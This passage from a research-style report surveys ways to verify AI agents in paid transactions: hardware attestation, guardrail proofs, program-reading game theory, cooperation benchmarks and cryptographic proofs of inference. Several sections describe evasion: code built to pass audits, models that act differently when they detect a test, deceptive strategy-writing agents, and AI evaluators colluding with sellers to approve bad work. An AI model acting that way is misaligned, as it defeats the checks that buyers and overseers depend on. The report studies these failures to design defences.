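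A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Allen and colleagues see two problems with using one to prove that the seller's code is safe. First, the proof concerns a fixed piece of code and does not show that the agent now dealing with the buyer is running it. Second, properties such as having no known vulnerabilities are hard to express in the mathematical form that these proofs require.

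They propose an audit by a language model that runs inside a TEE:

1. The seller's owner gives the private code to the auditing program.
2. The model looks for vulnerabilities, unsafe components and hidden ways to misuse the program.
3. The TEE signs the findings together with the code's hash. The code never leaves the TEE.
4. When the seller later offers to do the $20 job, its own hardware attests that it is running code with that hash.
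5. The buyer checks that the two hashes match and reads the findings.

This connects the audit to the running agent, which a proof about a stored copy of the code would not do. For the hashes to match, the auditor has to inspect exactly what the seller's hardware will measure, or build the program from its source code. The audit also doesn't cover anything the measurement leaves out. For example, the owner can load a new prompt after the audit without changing the code's hash, and the auditor will never have seen that prompt.

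*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) presents a design of this kind. A language-model auditor inspects the private files with software tools, links its questions and the answers in a hash chain, and signs the result. Capping the number of questions limits leakage of private information to about 80 bits per session, by the paper's calculation. The auditor can run a small open-weight model entirely inside the TEE, which gives the most privacy, or send requests to a more capable model outside it.

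Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the audit's value depends heavily on the auditor's ability. A weak auditor can sign a favourable report on dangerous code. They leave open how reliable these audits are and how well they would withstand code written to pass while hiding a flaw. An owner who could run the auditor repeatedly in private might keep altering a dishonest program until it passed.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

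*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures a public guardrail, a program that checks or restricts what an agent does, and leaves the rest of the agent private. The system puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

The TEE measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the private agent. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes the hash. If everything matches, the guardrail ran when the agent produced that response.

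In the $20 job, the guardrail might reject any postcode that the seller had not looked up in a named directory. The buyer would then have evidence that the seller did not invent the postcodes, without seeing how the seller's agent works.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. They used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. All the models ran outside the TEE, so users also had to trust the companies that provided them.

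| Step | With proof | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Response in the content-safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response in the factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Creating the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34 percent, which matches the first two rows, but the average of all four rows is 30 percent.

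The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one. If the $20 job took an hour, using this machine instead of the ordinary one would add about 18 cents to the seller's costs, or 9 percent of its $2 profit.

The researchers also simulated tampering. The checks caught a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the signed document in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. In these tests, the researchers did not try to get bad content past a guardrail running as intended. Llama Guard 3 missed 46 percent of the unsafe content in the experiments, and Loki missed 19 percent of the false claims.

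Jin and colleagues therefore warn against treating proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can study it for ways around it. In their example, a financial news agent gives users false advice and still presents a valid proof. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for instance by running its own commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts and other material that cannot run as code. They also want users to insist on well-tested guardrails, but leave the wider community to decide which ones qualify.

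### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), which is for agents that deal with agents in other organisations, checks the agent's settings without trusted hardware. It also checks the caller's key and certificate and the agent's permissions, and keeps a signed log.

The check on settings covers the model, one web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, an organisation lists the approved versions in its agent's identity token. The machine hosting the agent then signs a report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the list.

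A simulation of eight organisations tested the design, and the attack experiments used two of them. Most of the 14 kinds of attack had 75 trials, covering five models, five wordings and three repetitions.

| Attack | Stopped before the settings check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | 0% | 100% |
| Replaced search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The replacement model did its job normally, so its behaviour didn't reveal the switch. Turning on all of ATI's blocking checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 percent. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of those figures from how the checks work instead of running the trials. For the 11 attacks they tested in every configuration, the share rose from 40 to 80 percent. For attacks that hid instructions in data the agent read, ATI raised the share only from 51 to 52 percent.

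All eight organisations ran in a single process on one computer. The settings check was an ordinary comparison in that process, with no signed report or hardware evidence. It ran only when a request entered the federation. It identified the search tool by its module and function name, so it might miss a change inside a function that kept its name. The 100 percent results therefore show that a comparison catches these changes when the host reports the settings truthfully. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI cannot detect false reports from a host that an attacker controls.

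Hardware attestation could make the reports harder to fake, but the caller's organisation would still choose the approved settings. If the seller's owner approved a prompt instructing the seller to return the file untouched, the prompt would match its hash and pass. ATI is better suited to detecting tampering at an honest organisation than to exposing a dishonest owner.

### When the seller owns the hardware

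In 2025, researchers undermined attestation on machines they physically controlled. The manufacturers say these TEEs protect against hostile software, not against someone with physical access. Allen and colleagues note that Intel describes this as a trade-off in its documentation.

This matters a great deal if the seller's owner keeps the machine at home, because the owner has unlimited access to it and a financial reason to attack it. A successful attack could let the owner sign false Evidence for any program, most obviously the one with the best record. A forged measurement becomes more valuable as buyers rely more on the program's reputation. If the attack cost $2,000 and each cheated job brought in an extra $18, the owner would recover the cost after 112 jobs and could continue until Verifiers stopped accepting the machine's Evidence.

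If the seller rents its machine from a large cloud company, the seller's owner cannot easily open the machine. The buyer then relies on the cloud company to guard its data centres and on the manufacturer to protect the attestation keys. Both are established companies with far more than $20 to lose. The buyer still needs to know where the machine is, because a processor's valid signature does not show who physically controls it. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that adds evidence that the host is a particular registered machine in a secure data centre.

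Renting does not remove every risk. Allen and colleagues report that a flaw in one manufacturer's processors made it possible to forge attestations using software alone. They also point out that a manufacturer could secretly help a spy agency produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. This is unlikely to threaten a $20 payment, but it could matter to agents that handle state secrets or very large payments.

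If the seller runs on its own hardware, the buyer should give the attestation little more weight than the seller's own signed claim. The buyer would be safer putting the $20 in escrow until somebody has checked the file.

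## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's programs

If a buyer and a seller can check each other's programs before they trade, each program can base its behaviour on what the other will do. In theory, this lets two agents trust each other even if they will never trade again and nobody else will hear how the deal went. Taking a new name gives neither side an advantage, because each program's decision depends on the other's code and not on its name.

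### A single exchange with no future

Suppose the buyer and seller in the $20 job act at the same moment. The buyer either pays or keeps its money, and the seller sends either the clean file or the untouched one. The clean file is worth $25 to the buyer and costs the seller $18 to produce.

| | Seller cleans the file | Seller returns it untouched |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | Buyer gains $5, seller gains $2 | Buyer loses $20, seller gains $20 |
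| **Buyer doesn't pay** | Buyer gains $25, seller loses $18 | Both get nothing |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, the buyer is $20 better off not paying and the seller is $18 better off not cleaning. Both therefore cheat ("defect", in game theory) and get nothing, although an honest exchange would have left both better off. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

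In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's code and then chooses the move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe his best-known example, CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

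```
if the other program's text is identical to this one:
    cooperate   (pay, or clean the file)
else:
    defect      (keep the money, or return the file untouched)
```

If both sides submit CliqueBot, the buyer pays and the seller cleans the file. Neither owner could do better by submitting something else:

- If the seller's owner submits any other program, the buyer's CliqueBot doesn't pay. The seller then gets nothing if it returns the file untouched and loses $18 if it cleans it. Both are worse than the $2 profit.
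- If the buyer's owner submits any other program, the seller's CliqueBot returns the file untouched. The buyer then gets nothing if it keeps its money and loses $20 if it pays. Both are worse than gaining $5.

The seller can no longer take $20 without cleaning the file, because the buyer's program pays only a program that will clean it. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game between programs. Tennenholtz called this kind of equilibrium a program equilibrium.

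Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If the buyer's and seller's owners both submit programs that always defect, neither owner can make the other's program cooperate by submitting a different one. Either owner could switch to CliqueBot without doing worse, but would gain nothing unless the other switched as well.

CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its text. Every trader would have to adopt the same version, and a bug fix would split the market into two groups that cheated each other.

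### Programs that look for a proof

A more tolerant program bases its decision on what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. In 2014, Bárász and colleagues introduced one such program, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues later described DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. In the $20 job, the buyer's DupocBot would search for a proof that the seller's program will clean the file when it faces this buyer, and would pay only if it found one.

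DupocBot never pays a cheat, as long as the logical system it uses proves only true statements. It pays a simple program that cleans files for everyone, because it is easy to prove that the program will clean them.

Two DupocBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other will cooperate only if it finds a proof too. A theorem from mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, gets them out of this. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give it as

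□(□P → P) → □P

where □ means "it is provable that". Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that *if* P has a proof, then P is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove this conditional can also prove P itself. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed that this still works when the programs search only for proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough.

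A program's default move, the one it makes when it finds no proof, affects whether it can be exploited. CupodBot does the reverse of DupocBot, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet, showing that CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A buyer that pays unless it can prove the seller will cheat would therefore lose $20 to a seller that works only if it can prove the buyer will pay.

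Duclaux and colleagues also let populations of eight programs compete, with the more successful programs becoming more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium. In a version with ten programs, 97.5 percent did. The outcomes of two pairings among the eight programs depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When they reversed their assumption about it, 95.9 percent of populations reached full cooperation.

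They worked out these outcomes mathematically because running the proof searches would be impractical. Lin and colleagues add that no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Instead of proving what another program will do, an agent can run it to see, but two programs that simulate each other can go on forever. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, each program cooperates a small fraction of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If that fraction is 5 percent, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before stopping, and then both cooperate. A seller that always cheated would collect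 $20 from 5 percent of these buyers, or $1 per job on average, which is less than the $2 it could make honestly.

### Three assumptions, and what attestation can supply

All of this assumes that each side runs the program it shows, that the other side can analyse that program, and that nobody can replace it before the exchange ends.

Hardware attestation can satisfy the first assumption for the code it measures. It suits CliqueBot especially well because two programs' text can be compared by comparing their hashes. A buyer's agent could require the seller's agent to have the same measurement as its own.

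Attestation doesn't make a program easier to analyse. The seller's owner can publish the source code, but if a language model decides what to do with the file, the buyer can learn little from the code around the model about whether the program will clean the file. The theory also treats cleaning the file as a definite move, although a program can do it well or badly.

Attestation only partly supplies the third assumption, because the owner can still switch the machine off once the money arrives.

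Without the first assumption, cooperation can fail. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes when each side submits a single program are those of the original game. In the $20 job, one such player is enough to prevent cooperation. For example, the seller's owner could use an unmeasured prompt to tell the program to return the file untouched. The buyer's program receives the same evidence either way, so the owner gains $18 by cheating. A buyer that understands this won't pay, so both sides defect.

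Testing the seller on sample files has the same weakness if the seller can tell a test from a real job.

### Can language models read each other's programs?

Language models can read code without proving anything about it, which might make these ideas practical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers then ran the programs to check the predictions.

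The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time on the original code. It scored 88.0 percent when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84.2 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Asking models to reason step by step helped a lot. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original code. Newer models would probably do better, but a cheating seller would write its program to deceive a reader, and the test included no programs of that kind.

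How much an 88 percent accurate reader helps a buyer depends on how many sellers are dishonest. Suppose the reader is equally likely to misjudge honest and dishonest programs. If half of all sellers are honest, 88 percent of those that pass the check will be honest, above the 80 percent a buyer needs to pay first. If only 30 percent are honest, the figure falls to 76 percent, and the buyer should refuse even sellers that pass.

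Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

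All three types generally scored best against the agents told not to deceive, but exploited them only moderately. In simulated competition between the types, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents could be stable.

Each pair of agents played ten rounds in each of ten stages, so these games don't test trust between strangers who meet once. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on the history of play, often using variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity, which disposable identities would undermine.

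### Strategies in plain language

Glass's game is closer to a single meeting. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of value and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and the dictator's choice can depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the dictator's strategy. Each of nine strategies was played as dictator against all nine, including itself, for 81 decisions.

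| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except those who are too generous to cheats | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with a player that always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Players with norms of reciprocal cooperation | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Players who seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
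| Universalizability | Players whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Players whose choices depend on whom they face | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Seven of the nine strategies were conditional, which put Selfish at a disadvantage. But Cooperation coalition did at least as well as Selfish against each of the nine, so Selfish could not have outscored it in any mix of them.

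GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of Claude's 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched 78. Using a model to read the other program is more tolerant than CliqueBot, since a model can recognise the same strategy in different words, but it adds the risk that one cooperator will defect against another because of a misreading.

When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule "share if the other would share" is consistent with either both sharing or both taking. Claude chose sharing because it considered reciprocity a cooperative idea. Glass acknowledges that logic alone doesn't require that choice, so the result depends partly on the judge.

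Even strategies designed with good intentions can end up taking from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards cheats. Chivalry takes from any strategy that would mistreat Generous, including Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return.

The scores use a logarithmic scale, on which half the money is worth well over half as much as all of it. If players valued each unit equally, sharing would create no overall gain, and Glass finds that there would be no case for cooperation. The $20 job doesn't depend on the logarithmic scale, because an honest trade creates $7 of value in plain dollars.

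The game also builds in the first and third assumptions. The judge carries out exactly the document each player published, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. The result supports conditional strategies where those assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of whether agents could meet them.

### Four other ways to sustain cooperation

Glass suggests adding published strategies to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares other ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund.

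Left alone, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then tried four changes to the games:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see what those partners did in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also see how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
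- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator move for them under a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone has handed over their move.
- **Contracts.** Players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. Results are on a scale from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated). The last column gives the results after simulated competition made the more successful models more common.

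| Mechanism | Average across all models | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues had proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the poor result for reputation surprised them. The records in the experiment were accurate, and players could not hide bad rounds or change their names. Even a perfect system of receipts might therefore do little if agents use the records badly. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the last round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners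 who had no history, which gives a newcomer little reason to build a record. The models saw only three rounds of history and had no agreed norm for interpreting it, so a better design might lead to more cooperation.

Contracts and mediation worked best, but the experiment assumed that contracts would be enforced and mediators would follow their published rules. If agents had disposable identities, someone would have to hold the money or be able to reach the owners to ensure this.

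The benchmark did not include games in which players read each other's programs. Tewolde and colleagues leave those games to future work. Glass argues that models that defect against an unknown opponent might cooperate once they can read its strategy. The dictator game doesn't test this directly, because the models applied strategies someone else had written instead of choosing their own.

### When transparency helps agents collude

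Cooperation between two agents can harm a third. Suppose two sellers compete for the $20 job. If both charge $24 and each gets half the work, each makes an average of $3 per job. Either could charge $23 instead, win every job and make $5, so competition should push the price down towards the $18 cost. But if each seller can read the other's pricing program, both can submit programs that charge $24 only if the other does too. Neither seller then gains by undercutting, and the buyer's gain falls from $5 to $1.

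The same method could let a seller and an evaluator agree to approve an untouched file and split the $20. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about this kind of collusion, in which AI systems that are supposed to check one another cover for one another instead. In their experiments, programs received only partial information about their opponents. Except in narrow ranges at low levels of transparency, more information increased both the most cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged from competition between programs, which is harmful when the cooperation is collusion.

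One proposal is for designers to control transparency, limiting what agents know about one another where collusion would be harmful. A market could let a buyer inspect a seller's program but hide it from rival sellers. This is difficult to enforce when identities are disposable, because a rival can pose as a buyer.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that regulators and security teams can also inspect the programs that agents disclose to each other, which partly answers the objection. A rule such as "charge $24 if the other seller does" would be easy to spot. But an owner who expected an inspection could disguise the rule, and the inspector, like the buyer, would then have to work out what a program will do when its author wants to mislead the reader.

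## Checking that the work itself was done properly

A buyer that can't predict what a seller's program will do can still check the work afterwards. In the $20 job, the seller might claim that it ran the agreed cleaning program on the buyer's file, that the returned file passes an agreed test, or that the file is good. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

Suppose the agreed program asks a language model to fill in each missing postcode. The seller can run it as promised and still return a file with 300 gaps, because the model didn't know the answers. If the agreed test only requires every record to have a real postcode, the seller can skip the program and pass by copying one real postcode into every gap, but the file will be useless. Another seller might use a program nobody agreed to and return an excellent file.

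Allen and colleagues list three doubts about any automated decision: whether the program does what the user wanted, whether it ran on the right inputs, and whether the output came from that program and those inputs. Cryptography can help with the last two, but someone has to judge the first.

| Method | What the checker needs | What the checker learns | Cost | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
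| Repeating the computation | The program, the inputs and any model weights | Whether the two outputs match | About one more run | Honest runs may differ |
| Proof of computation | The proof, the input, the output and a fingerprint of the model | Whether that model produced that output | Tens of times the cost of running the model | The model may be bad at the job |
| Statistical test | The output and usually the model's weights | How likely it is that the named model produced the output | Often less than generating the output | Short outputs; very similar models |
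| Certificate of validity | A proof and a formally written policy | Whether an action or file satisfies the policy | Depends on the policy | The policy leaves something out |
| Random sample | Some of the records and a way to judge them | Roughly how many records could be bad | Rises with the number checked | Rare errors; errors that involve several records |

### Repeating the computation

The buyer could run the cleaning program itself and compare the two files, but it would then pay the $18 cost of the work and have no need for a seller. Rerunning the program makes more sense when the buyer does it occasionally or only after a dispute.

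In refereed delegation, the buyer gives the same job to two sellers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee looks for the first step at which their computations differ. It compares their states halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then reruns that one step to see who was wrong. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the scheme needs only one honest provider among several. But hiring two sellers would cost the buyer $40 for a dataset worth $25 to it, and one owner could run both.

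Like a PeerReview witness, the referee needs honest sellers to produce identical results, which language models often don't. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this problem by running the model in integer arithmetic, where rounding doesn't depend on the order of additions.

### How a proof of computation works

A succinct proof lets someone check a computation with much less work than the computation took. If it is also zero-knowledge, it keeps the model's weights and other private data hidden. Unlike hardware attestation, it protects the buyer even if the seller owns the machine, because it relies on mathematics and not on a sealed processor. For a language model, it works roughly as follows:

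1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later.
2. It expresses the model as an exact calculation on integers.
3. It runs the model on the buyer's prompt and commits to all the intermediate results.
4. It proves the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, with a method called sumcheck.
5. It proves the remaining steps by showing that each pair of input and output appears in a table of permitted pairs.
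6. It reveals the committed data at a few random points, and the buyer checks that everything fits together.

Sumcheck lets the buyer check a long sum without adding up the terms. A small example is the sum of the four values that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy takes when x and y are each 0 or 1. The provider claims that this sum is 18.

- The provider adds up the terms over y and sends the result, g(x) = 5 + 8x. The buyer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 13 = 18.
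- The buyer picks a random x, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 61. The provider sends h(y) = f(7, y) = 15 + 31y, and the buyer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 15 + 46 = 61.
- The buyer picks a random y, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 170. It then checks that f(7, 5) is also 170.

If the provider had claimed a total of 20, it would have had to send a different formula, such as 5 + 10x. That formula matches the true one only at x = 0, so for any other x the provider would have to defend another false total in the next round. Solberg's system draws these random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities, so there is almost no chance of drawing one where the two formulas match. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds. In practice a hash function chooses the random numbers, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone.

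The provider has to do a lot of computation because the proof must account for every intermediate result. To prove one run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), Solberg's system had to commit to about 600 billion numbers and look up about 700 billion table entries.

### Proving times in 2026

Proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an overly pessimistic estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 18 days to prove 2,000 generated tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days for commitments. The estimate assumes a separate proof and a new commitment for every token, but Solberg notes that zkLLM commits to a model only once, and Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that prove a whole reply together.

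In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that its prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor (GPU). Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

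| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Compared with running the model | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | Not given | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Not given | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 50 times | Solberg |
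| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | 41 times | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 72 to 94 times | Help Net Security |

Comparisons between proving and running the model depend on how fast the ordinary software is. Solberg's figure of 50 compares the proof with a serving program written for the same integer model. The figure rises to about 90 against a faster 8-bit version of the model. Each team measured its own system, and the hardware and guarantees differed between teams.

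Short requests can take especially long to prove per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model on 32 CPU threads. Going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time by only about 1.8 times, so a provider saves a lot of time per token by proving more text at once.

A buyer can check a proof without a GPU or the model's weights. Checking takes about 17 seconds for FlashProve and 19 seconds for Solberg's 4,096-token proof. Solberg's GPU did the original work in 1.86 seconds, so a buyer with the weights and a suitable GPU would get an answer sooner by rerunning the integer model.

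Suppose the seller's model processes 200 tokens for each of the 10,000 records, or 2 million in all. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving the whole job would cost about $31, more than the job's price. If an ordinary script handled most records and only 500 hard ones needed the model, the proofs would cost about $1.60, still most of the seller's $2 profit.

### What a proof of inference covers

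A provider that wants to prove its replies has to run the integer model, which can be slightly worse than the original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. The integer version scored 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 83.2 percent for the original.

FlashProve has the same restriction. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from conventional software with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. A buyer that insisted on an exact match would have rejected all of them, even though the providers had done nothing wrong. Song (2026) tries in *FlashProve-Next* to prove replies from unmodified software, including its random choices of words. One proof took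 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

A buyer also has to check exactly what a proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request. FlashProve can also check every token, but Solberg points out that this option uses a looser standard and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a valid shorter one. Sable's proofs cover every token, the decision to stop and any random choices. But they are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

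If a model's weights are secret, the commitment shows the buyer only that the same model produced each reply. The buyer needs evidence from someone else that this is the model it wanted. Even with that evidence, a valid proof shows only that the model produced a particular postcode, which may still be wrong.

### Testing which model produced an output

Statistical tests take less computation because they allow for small differences between honest runs. *DiFR* divides them into checks of activations, the numbers a model computes internally, and checks of how the model chose its tokens. Solberg describes one activation check, TOPLOC, in which the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of its activations with the reply. A checker runs the same model on the finished text and tests whether the resulting activations are close enough to the provider's.

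This can be much faster than writing the text again, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. Solberg's serving program took 1.3 seconds to read 4,096 tokens, or about 0.3 milliseconds each, and 37 milliseconds to write each new one. The gap is smaller when a server writes many replies together.

The checker can instead compare the tokens. In Solberg's test text, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the full version on 95.5 percent of next tokens. If an honest provider with different hardware agreed on 99 percent, a reply of 1,000 tokens would contain about 10 differences on average, compared with 45 from a provider that had secretly substituted the 8-bit version. By rejecting replies with more than 25 differences, the checker would rarely mistake one provider for the other. In a reply of ten tokens, both providers would most likely show no differences,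 so a test on one short answer would be nearly useless.

If the provider can recognise test questions, it can use the right model for those and a cheaper one for real jobs. Testing the replies to real jobs avoids this. But no test of this kind covers the rest of the seller's software, which could delete a third of the records from the right model's output.

### Certificates of validity

A buyer often doesn't care which program the seller ran, as long as the result satisfies certain rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to an agent's action a proof that it satisfies such rules. Somebody writes the rules as a predicate, a formal statement that is either true or false of an action. A compiler turns the predicate into equations, and the agent or a helper program proves that the action satisfies them. The recipient checks the proof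 and refuses the action if the check fails.

In Gabbay's translation, a true statement has the value zero and a false one has a positive value. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is zero.

Suppose the buyer pays for the seller's postcode lookups and requires it to use directory 7 or directory 9, and to charge exactly what the directory charged. If *d* is the directory's number, *a* is what the seller charges and *b* is what the directory charged, the policy becomes

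(*d* − 7)²(*d* − 9)² + (*a* − *b*)² = 0

A seller that used directory 7 and passed on a charge of 3 cents gets 0. A seller that used directory 8 gets 1, and so does a seller that used directory 9 but charged 4 cents for a 3-cent lookup. The certificate contains the proof, the key and settings for checking it, identifiers for the policy and the compiler's version, the proposed action, and any public data.

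The policy's author or the system's operator has to get the predicate right. Gabbay warns that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise, that the compiler has no bugs, or that the proof system's settings are right. In the $20 job, the buyer should write the predicate or at least approve it, because the seller would prefer one that is easy to satisfy.

It is easy to leave a necessary requirement out of the predicate. A rule that applies to every record becomes a sum over all the records, which is zero if each record satisfies the rule or if there are no records. A seller could therefore return an empty file with a valid certificate that every date in it is correct. To prevent this, the predicate could require each raw record to point either to its cleaned version or to the record it duplicates.

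Gabbay uses pointers like this in an example about powers of numbers. A certificate for 2² = 4 must also contain the steps for 2¹ and 2⁰, and it fails if either is missing, even though the answer is right. A predicate could similarly require each postcode to point to an entry in a named directory, though the directory might still be out of date.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, apply a similar idea to permissions. Their proof shows that a policy permits a particular agent to make a particular request in particular circumstances, without revealing private details. A buyer's agent could use it to show that its owner has authorised a $20 purchase without revealing that the limit is $25. If the seller knew the limit, it might demand the full $25. Their working prototype covers only part of the design and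 leaves out the circumstances. They also note that proving a request was permitted does not prove that the agent carried out that request rather than a different one.

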